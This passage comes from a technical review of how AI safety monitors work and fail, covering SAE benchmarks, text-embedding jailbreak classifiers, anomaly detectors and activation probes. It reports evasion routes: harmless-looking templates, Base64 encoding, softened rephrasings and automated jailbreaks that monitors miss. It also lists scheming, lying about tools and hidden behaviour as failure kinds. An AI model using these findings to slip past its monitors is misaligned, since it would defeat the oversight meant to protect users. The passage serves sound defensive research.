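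The probing scores all fell within a narrow range, however, so some of these rankings could be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured this noise by running each test five times on the same SAE. Chanin, who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, calculates that two single runs of its original single-latent probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A later version that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets needs a difference of only 0.004. The gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random SAEs is therefore close to the noise in the original test, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces noise. Naihin and Stambler's gap of 0.146 is well above the noise.

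Two of the benchmark's other measures failed more seriously. The first trains a classifier on data where two attributes always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male, then removes the latents for the unwanted attribute and checks whether the bias goes away. The second removes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, the first measure at its standard setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Part of the original case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on these measures, so that part deserves less weight.

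Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting. The rankings from different measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08 (1 means the same order and 0 no relationship), compared with 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four SAEs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is therefore the steadiest measure available, which helps explain why developers rely on it even though it isn't what a monitor needs.

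The artificial data allowed a more direct test of whether better SAEs make better detectors. It had 16,384 known features, and each of the 35 SAEs had 4,096 latents, roughly enough to cover the most common quarter of those features. Chanin measured each SAE's quality by how closely the directions of its latents matched the true features, then correlated quality with the accuracy of probes that used 1, 4 or 16 latents.

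| What the probe had to detect | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One rarer feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of rarer features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Better SAEs made better detectors of common features. But probes using 16 latents detected one common feature with over 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, although SAE quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so even a mediocre SAE was good enough for that feature. For rarer features, SAE quality had little or no positive relationship with accuracy. Chanin included these features as a control and expected this result, since the SAEs lacked the capacity to represent them. A monitor for a rare danger may face the same problem, in which case a better overall SAE score would be little evidence that it detects the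 danger better.

### Interpretability scores and steering

Automatic interpretability scores are also a weak guide to how useful an SAE is, at least for steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time.

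The correlation between interpretability and steering performance depended heavily on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, steering improved by an average of 53% over the best existing selection method, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

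Steering is a different task from detection, so these correlations may not carry over. A latent could fire on every request for malware without making the model write malware when amplified, and a latent that steers well could miss many of those requests. Two studies provide more direct evidence. Tian and colleagues found highly interpretable latents that missed most similar texts, and Naihin and Stambler's SAEs had similar interpretability scores but very different probing results.

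The score can also be high for labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One automatic method gives a high score to the label "fires on every 'stop'", because that label covers all the cases where the latent fires.

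## Monitors built on text embeddings

A monitor built on text embeddings can screen requests for any language model because it doesn't need the model's activations. But its encoder learned to place related texts close together, and a dangerous request can be very similar in meaning to a harmless one.

Some monitors pass the embedding to a classifier trained on harmful and benign examples. Others give a request the label of its nearest neighbours among stored examples, or block it if its embedding is similar enough to that of a known unsafe prompt. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung et al., 2024) mentions several existing systems of the last kind. Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A classifier can learn to give more weight to the parts of an embedding that reflect harm, so it depends less than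 a plain similarity score on what the encoder's training emphasised.

### What contrastive training rewards

For a text $a$, a related text $p$ and unrelated texts $n_1,\dots,n_m$, a common form of the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(a,p)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(a,p)/\tau)+\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(a,n_j)/\tau)}$$

where each cosine compares two embeddings and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The encoder lowers this loss by ignoring whatever differs between $a$ and $p$. It needs to keep only enough to tell $p$ from the unrelated texts, and if those concern other subjects, the topic is enough.

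*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses the example sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The encoder that Reflex-Guard uses, bge-small-en-v1.5, gives this sentence a similarity of 0.89 to a close paraphrase and 0.95 to its negation. None of the nine encoders in the comparison scored the paraphrase higher than the negation.

Training may leave this uncorrected because the loss can be close to zero without the encoder representing negation. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and a batch contains the sentence, its paraphrase and 63 unrelated sentences that each have a similarity of 0.5 to the original. The loss is then about 0.03, so there is almost nothing left to improve. If the batch also included the negated sentence among the texts to push away, the loss would be about 1.47, and the encoder could lower it only by representing the negation.

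The polar bear sentence is a harder case than most. For pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent, the main encoders in Cao's study scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time. In longer sentences a negation can have even less effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two long sentences that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. With one of them negated, the similarity is 0.98.

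### Same topic, different intent

Kim and colleagues compared matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts using 11 encoders. They rescaled the similarities so that 0 is the average for two random prompts and 1 means identical embeddings. Pairs that differed in context, such as how to steal a car and how to steal one in the video game *GTA 4*, averaged 0.59. Pairs about history, such as why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to, averaged 0.64. Pairs in which one prompt used a violent word figuratively averaged only 0.36, so the encoders captured some differences that matter for safety.

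A monitor that stored the question about stealing a car might therefore block the gaming question too. But these averages don't show that a classifier would fail, because a classifier can use even a small difference in the embedding if it is consistent.

### A harmful sentence in a long text

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) analyses a text embedding that is the average of $k$ sentence embeddings, each of length 1. If $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between two of the sentences, the average distance between the text and its sentences is

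$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

The more varied the text, the less its embedding resembles any one sentence. For example, suppose 19 harmless sentences have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and 0.2 to a harmful sentence among them. The whole text then has a similarity of 0.34 to the harmful sentence. Replacing the harmful sentence with a 20th harmless one would lower that similarity to 0.28. A threshold would have to fall between those two numbers, but harmless documents may well differ by more than that in their similarity to the harmful sentence.

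Real encoders process the sentences together instead of averaging separate embeddings, but the paper found the same trend in them. Developers can test their own encoder with the method in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), which inserts a passage into a text and measures how much the embedding changes.

### Fluent false answers

Some hallucination detectors assume that a false answer will be less similar than a true one to the documents it should rely on. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a detector that combines embedding similarity with two related scores, at a threshold meant to catch 95% of false answers. The detector flagged no true answers when the false answers were taken from other questions, but when language models had written the false answers, it flagged 88% of the true answers in the RAGTruth dataset and all of them in HaluEval.

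On HaluEval the score averaged 0.332 for false answers and 0.302 for true ones, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If the scores followed bell curves, the AUROC would be only about 0.56. Sinha also tried other detectors on HaluEval:

| Detector | False answers caught | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of OpenAI embeddings | 95% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder, which reads both texts together | 95% | 99% |
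| Entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67% | 7% |

The judge also caught fewer false answers, but this explains little of its advantage. Sinha estimates that the embedding monitor would still flag about 78% of true answers if it caught the same share of false answers as the judge.

The cross-encoder doesn't compress each text into a separate vector, so its failure suggests that compression was not the main problem here. Its objective is a likelier cause, because the model learned to rank documents by relevance, and a false answer can be relevant. But the entailment models, which were trained on a question much closer to factual support, also did badly, and the judge is a more capable model, so the comparison can't show how much a better objective alone would help. *Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro,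 2025) found differences in embedding distance between correct and hallucinated answers, but its detector reached only 66% accuracy.

### Reflex-Guard

Ahmed and colleagues' Reflex-Guard results are among the best for this kind of monitor. Their best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and had an AUROC of 0.990, even though the harmful test prompts came from different collections than the harmful training prompts. Its performance on disguised requests was much less consistent.

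| Disguise | Prompts | Caught at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix (GCG) | 60 | 100% |
| Base64 encoding, decoded before embedding | 100 | 100% |
| Base64 encoding, not decoded | 100 | 7% |
| Harmless-looking template (DrAttack) | 60 | 0% |

A meaningless suffix adds little to the embedding, so the harmful request still dominates it, whereas a template about research or education adds a lot of harmless meaning, much as the 19 harmless sentences did.

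Ahmed and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 for such templates, and report that this catches all 60 prompts with no false alarms. But their figures conflict. They say most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the new threshold. They also say no benign test prompt scored above 0.027, but the classifier's precision of 95.2% at the default threshold implies about 124 false alarms among the 2,000 benign prompts. It is therefore unclear how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause.

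The choice of data may also inflate the main result. Every benign prompt in training and testing came from AlpacaEval, and every harmful one came from somewhere else, so a classifier could score well by recognising AlpacaEval's style. About 800 of the 2,568 harmful test prompts came from a Bengali collection, and there were no benign Bengali prompts, so a detector that flagged all Bengali text would have classified them correctly.

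### Results on other collections

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on frozen embeddings. It missed 22% of jailbreaks in their own test set and 81% in ToxicChat, a separate collection of prompts to a chatbot. It missed only 4% in JailbreakHub, which came from the same source as most of the training data. With a different encoder, the same kind of classifier missed 30% in ToxicChat, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 4.6%.

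Similarity search shows the same pattern. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares each prompt with a fixed set of English jailbreaks. On well-known jailbreak templates, this method reached an AUROC of up to 0.993 and caught 78–92% of attacks with at most 1% false alarms, even across languages. It was unreliable on more varied or rephrased unsafe prompts. On one English benchmark, storing half of the example set instead of a quarter raised recall from 94.8% to 96.4%, but it also raised false alarms from 63.2% to 71.0%.

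Prompt injections, which are instructions planted to take control of a model, also seem hard to detect from text embeddings. The best classifier in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) had an AUROC of 0.764.

The encoder's objective, the compression into one vector and the classifier's training data could each cause failures like these. A low score on a new collection doesn't show which one did. Identifying the cause takes experiments that change one of them and keep the others fixed.

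### Changing the objective

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compared the same encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, before and after fine-tuning on safety labels. They used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1+\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}^+}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{P}^-}\exp\left[\lambda(s_n-s_p)\right]\right)$$

where $s_p$ is the similarity of a pair with the same safety label, $s_n$ is that of a pair with different labels, and $\lambda$ is a scale. Two harmful prompts now count as related even if their topics have nothing in common, and a harmful and a benign prompt count as unrelated even if they share a topic.

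Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four datasets. The size of the vector and the type of decision rule stayed the same, so the gain came from the encoder's new training. But the rule assigned each prompt to the nearest cluster of harmful or benign examples, and a trained classifier might have extracted more from the frozen embeddings. The gain therefore probably overstates how much information those embeddings lacked.

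Cao's results also suggest that frozen embeddings contain information that similarity scores don't use. Cao left the encoders unchanged but gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% on a harder test, where the encoder had to pick the correct paraphrase out of three sentences. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for the text embeddings of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" moved the embeddings in a fairly consistent direction, but the models' similarity scores did not properly use this shift.

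*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested several decision rules on the same frozen embeddings of models' responses. Every test prompt had both safe and unsafe responses, which largely prevented a detector from succeeding by recognising risky prompts. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four encoders.

| Decision rule | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
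| Similarity to the average safe response | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Direction from the average unsafe response to the average safe one | 0.59–0.62 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63–0.70 | 0.73–0.84 |

The first rule, which like some anomaly detectors uses only safe examples, performed at about chance. The average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses pointed in nearly the same direction, so a response's similarity to one was almost the same as its similarity to the other. Using labels for both classes helped a good deal, but even logistic regression was far from reliable.

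Kadadekar used two sentence encoders and two Qwen language models, averaging the Qwen models' token vectors. With logistic regression, both Qwen models did better than both sentence encoders on these datasets. Training for similarity may have made the sentence encoders lose some information about safety, but the Qwen models' larger size and longer vectors could also explain the difference.

Galinkin and Sablotny suggest that a frozen encoder with a separate classifier works better than end-to-end training. In their tests, the fine-tuned detector PromptGuard flagged 51% of benign prompts in JailbreakHub, compared with 0.4% for their random forest. But PromptGuard was trained on different data, and it did better on ToxicChat, where it missed 19% of jailbreaks with 2% false alarms. They left a direct comparison of frozen and fine-tuned encoders to future work.

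The fine-tuned encoder in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) beat several much larger safety judges on held-out data, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, but it did not beat the strongest ones. The judges often disagreed with one another about the right label, so small differences in performance are hard to interpret.

### The limits of one vector

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that when each text is embedded as a single vector, the vector's dimension limits how many different sets of documents a search can return as its top results, however the embedding is trained. In one dimension, for example, each document is a single number, and its score is that number multiplied by the query's number. The top result is always the document with the largest or smallest number, so no query can rank a document between them first.

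*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) proves that models with several vectors per text can represent some rankings exponentially more efficiently than models with one. On a benchmark based on the proof, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but helped multi-vector models substantially. Both kinds of model were trained for the task, so the comparison separates the effect of compressing a text into one vector from the effect of the training objective.

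These limits apply to search, where each query may need a different set of documents. A monitor makes the same yes-or-no decision about every request, and one number can represent that decision. The results are therefore more relevant to monitors that search a database of known attacks than to those that use a trained classifier. A single vector can also represent negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 to move the embeddings of sentences away from those of their negations, which made the model more sensitive to negation without adding any vectors.

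A classifier can only use information that the encoder keeps in the vector. A general encoder isn't trained for the classifier's specific question, so it has to fit that information into limited space along with everything else. Its objective determines what it keeps, which makes the effects of compression and the objective hard to separate completely.

### The classifier's training data

A detector that doesn't use embeddings can also fail on new data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on how often words and short character sequences appear. On familiar sources, the best one came within a percentage point of a fine-tuned language model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On five new collections, F1 fell below 0.43 for all of them, and 72% of the attacks received confident "benign" scores. These classifiers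 had no trained encoder, so a mismatched encoder can't explain the failure.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) isolates the effect of training data more directly, with a classifier fine-tuned end to end. Adding just 24 attack examples raised its detection of encoded or split-up attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless prompts in those forms from 92.0% to 9.3%. According to the paper, the training data contained no harmless prompts in those forms, so the classifier learned to treat the format itself as a sign of attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tries to prevent such shortcuts by pairing harmful training prompts with harmless ones that share their topic and much of their vocabulary.

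Ordinary tests can hide the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes on activations, not embeddings, using 18 datasets. The probes' AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts than on prompts from a held-out dataset. Kadadekar found a related shortcut in the full PKU-SafeRLHF data, where a score computed from the prompts alone predicted response safety with an AUROC of up to 0.83.

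Fine-tuning the encoder on safety labels doesn't remove this dependence on the training data. Qiu and Li trained their system on each of their four datasets in turn and tested it on the other three. On average, it missed 26% of harmful prompts and flagged 33% of benign ones. A logistic regression classifier on the same fine-tuned embeddings missed 17% of harmful prompts but flagged 47% of benign ones.

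## Monitors that learn only from normal data

An anomaly detector learns what safe inputs look like and flags inputs that differ too much from them. It needs no examples of harm, so it could in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it is trained to describe normal data rather than to recognize harm, so it raises false alarms on harmless inputs that are unusual and misses harmful ones that look ordinary.

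### Reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance

Two scores are common. For reconstruction error, the developer trains an autoencoder on safe activations and measures how badly it rebuilds a new activation $x$:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the safe activations:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

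Without $\Sigma^{-1}$, this would be the ordinary distance from the average safe activation. $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each shift relative to how much safe activations vary in that direction, so even a small shift adds a lot to the distance where they hardly vary.

The example with a topic coordinate and a harm coordinate shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose that across safe requests, the topic coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the harm coordinate has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An autoencoder that can store only one number stores the topic and reconstructs harm as −1.

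| Request | Topic | Harm | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ordinary topic | 0 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, unusual topic | 60 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

Reconstruction error flags the harmful request because the encoder dropped the harm coordinate. A signal missing from the code can therefore still appear in the error. An autoencoder that kept both coordinates would reconstruct both requests perfectly and flag neither. Mahalanobis distance ranks the harmless request as more suspicious.

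Real activations also have thousands of directions unrelated to harm. Suppose safe activations vary independently in 4,096 directions, and harmful ones differ only by a shift of five standard deviations along one of them. A probe on that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance combines deviations along all 4,096 directions, and chance variation in the others hides most of the shift, so its AUROC would be only about 0.58.

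### The local-sparsity study

Chen and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing each input with similar safe inputs on a small number of SAE latents. They collected about 206,000 safe examples per model, covering mathematics, coding, general instructions and the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. For each example they recorded the activation at the last token of the model's response. Their simpler method has four steps:

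1. Encode the activations with an SAE trained on the same safe data.
2. Sort the codes into 50 to 200 clusters, each with a centre.
3. Keep only the latents that fire on the most safe inputs, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
4. Find the cluster centre nearest to a new input, and add up the differences between the two on the masked latents.

In symbols, the score is

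$$s(x)=\sum_{j\in M}\left|z_j(x)-\mu_{c,j}\right|$$

where $M$ is the mask, $z_j(x)$ is the strength of latent $j$ and $\mu_{c,j}$ is its average in the nearest cluster $c$. The other method learns a separate mask for each cluster, usually along with a small adjustment to the SAE, and uses reconstruction error as its score.

The unsafe test data consisted of requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. The table gives the mean AUROC over these three categories.

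| Detector | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, frequency mask | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.762 |
| SAE, learned masks | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.794 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.756 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.780 |
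| CVDD | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.672 | 0.545 |
| Supervised probe | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.982 |

A Gaussian mixture describes the safe activations with several bell curves instead of one. CVDD, a method from 2019, trains an encoder to place safe inputs near a few learned centres. Deep SVDD, an older, related method with a single centre, scored below 0.5 on three of the six models. A likely reason is that an encoder can bring safe inputs together by discarding whatever makes inputs differ, including signs of harm.

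On the five larger models, the best anomaly detector came within 0.04 to 0.08 of the supervised probe. The gap was much wider when false alarms had to be rare. At a 5% false-positive rate on Ministral, the frequency-mask detector caught 67.5% of unsafe cases and Mahalanobis distance 45.8%, while the probe caught 96.4%.

The SAE helped detectors that measure distance to a cluster centre. Replacing CVDD's encoder with an SAE raised its average AUROC on the larger models to 0.806, and the frequency-mask detector reached 0.904. But a Gaussian mixture on raw activations reached 0.903, so a developer could do about as well on average without an SAE. It's also unclear how much the masks need to differ by cluster. Choosing the most frequent latents separately for each cluster gave only 0.790, although the learned masks, which also differ by cluster, reached 0.909.

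The detectors still depended partly on unsafe labels, because Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the mask size by AUROC, which can't be calculated without unsafe examples. With the mask size fixed, using 100 clusters instead of 50 lowered Ministral's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768. On Qwen3, increasing the mask from 50 latents to 400 raised AUROC from 0.378 to 0.915. A developer with no unsafe examples might easily have picked a bad setting. The team tuned the competing methods by AUROC too, so the tuning affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

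Within a cluster, safe and unsafe inputs activated nearly the same masked latents, but at different strengths. A monitor that checked only which of these latents were active would have missed most of the signal.

### New harmless data and the 1% calibration

The original harmless test examples came from the same datasets as the harmless training examples. When Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets that the detector had not trained on (sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help), the frequency-mask detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning the detector usually scored harmless test examples as more anomalous than harmful ones. On Qwen2 1.5B, it flagged 92% of the new harmless examples.

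They then corrected the scores with labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The correction stretches and shifts the score separately in each cluster:

$$g(x)=a_c\,s(x)+b_c$$

The correction works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs mostly fall into different clusters. Two to nine clusters held half of all unsafe inputs, and none of these were among the few clusters that held half of the new harmless inputs. The correction can therefore lower scores in the harmless clusters without hiding many unsafe inputs. AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990 across the two SAE methods and six models, and false alarms on the new harmless data fell to at most 4.1%. The version with learned masks beat a supervised probe on all six models.

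One percent comes to about 3,100 unsafe examples, more than Tillman and Mossing's entire moderation dataset. The calibration data also came from the same collections as the test data, so the results don't show what would happen with an unfamiliar collection. Much smaller samples still helped. The frequency-mask detector reached 0.730 to 0.892 with only about ten labelled unsafe examples.

### A test on unseen kinds of harm

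The case for anomaly detection is that supervised monitors may fail on kinds of harm missing from their labels. Chen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show whether this happens, because they don't report the probe's performance on a category of harm left out of its training.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B as a guard model, which labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then combined its score with a Mahalanobis distance fitted to safe conversations, and set thresholds so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm.

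| Kind of failure | Caught by guard model | Caught by guard model plus Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
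| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The supervised monitor lost about two-thirds of its recall on new kinds of harm, so a probe's score on familiar harms overstates its advantage. Anomaly detection recovered only about seven percentage points of recall, and the combination still missed nearly all the insecure code and deception about tools. These results support adding an anomaly detector to a supervised monitor rather than replacing one with the other. Adding one also takes little compute compared with using a bigger model. In another model family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger.

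The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, whereas the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's safe data cut the combined monitor's rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Developers can therefore fix such false alarms quickly once they notice them, but they have to repeat the fix for each new kind of harmless input.

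Mahalanobis distance worked better on the guard model's activations than on the original pretrained model's, so training on safety labels improved the representation even for a detector that models only safe data. That training may also have removed useful information. In the guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and several new kinds of failure fell on the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had lost distinctions that its training data didn't require.

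### Whether these detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that failures like these are inherent in the approach. Most out-of-distribution detectors measure whether an input has unusual features or makes a classifier uncertain, not whether it came from a different distribution.

The evidence comes mainly from images. Training a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. When such a network was tested on dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. An "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, was used to measure how much information is missing in larger networks. Even the oracle made errors on hard cases, which suggests a limit for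 any detector that uses the same features.

Irrelevant features often caused the larger share of the error. Limiting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful principal components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing those components required examples of the unfamiliar images. Components that worked for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

Chen and colleagues' supervised probe is similar to the oracle. Its AUROC of 0.972 to 0.993 shows that the codes kept nearly all the information needed to recognise these harms. The anomaly detectors did worse mainly because they could not learn which differences mattered.

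A better model of normal data doesn't necessarily solve this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks larger values as more suspicious, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The same thing happened with image features, where making a Gaussian model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved detection. Researchers had already found by 2019 that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar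 images than to familiar ones.

Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helps only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives. In one test, a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters. Detection improves slowly as models get larger, and even an image model pretrained on internet-scale data left more than 5% error that no detector could remove.

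Other studies find these detectors unreliable. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image models and found that a model's classification accuracy poorly predicted how well detectors worked on it. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting material properties, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

Li and colleagues don't address a further problem for safety monitors, which is that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. A detector that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would still flag every harmless Swahili conversation if its training data contained no Swahili. Feng and colleagues' work isn't a reply to this argument, but it suggests a practical compromise of using anomaly scores to find conversations worth checking and something else to judge whether they are harmful.

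### Hidden behaviour and deliberate attacks

Anomaly detectors might also flag when a model reasons in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers, using features that included raw activations and SAE codes, and tested them on harder questions with new names. Some detectors did very well on arithmetic, but on the other tasks their average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was always below 0.8 and often near chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

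Attackers can also search for harmful inputs that look ordinary. Chen and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak attack on 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 98% of them with Llama 3 8B and 94% with Qwen2 1.5B. Their frequency-mask detector flagged none, even though the attack had not tried to evade it. They claim only that the detector catches new harms from users who aren't adapting their attacks to the defence, and they advise against using such detectors alone.

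A different representation of normal behaviour may be harder to imitate. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that tracks which harmless examples lie nearest to a prompt as it passes through the model's layers. On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that looked malicious. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) instead describes a representation trained to separate what a prompt asks for from how it frames the request. Its detector compares the framing with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts, so it should be less likely to flag a prompt just because its topic is unusual.

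## Probes on frozen model activations

Probes on raw activations have usually done better than monitors that use sparse codes or are trained only on normal data. But nobody trained the underlying language model to produce activations that suit a monitor.

Refusal training can lead a probe to detect refusal rather than harm. A model that refuses harmful requests must represent its decision to refuse, and in ordinary test data that decision nearly coincides with the harm label. If a model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, a probe that reads only the refusal decision has an AUROC of 0.98. Yet it catches none of the 20 harmful requests that the model answers, which are the only ones where a monitor could have made a difference. A probe may similarly learn to detect blunt language rather than harm if the harmful training examples mostly state their aim openly.

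### Requests the model would answer

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each: an indirect one that implied the aim, a direct one that stated it plainly, and a blunt one. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne ran each version through Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

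Karne had two graders compare the answers with the original requests to check whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the model was right to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were phrased bluntly but answered them when they were phrased more softly. For 297 of these, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne then set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. A third, Latent Guard, scores a request by whether its activations are more similar to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. The other four were guard models, which take only the text as input. The table gives the results for indirect requests.

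| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

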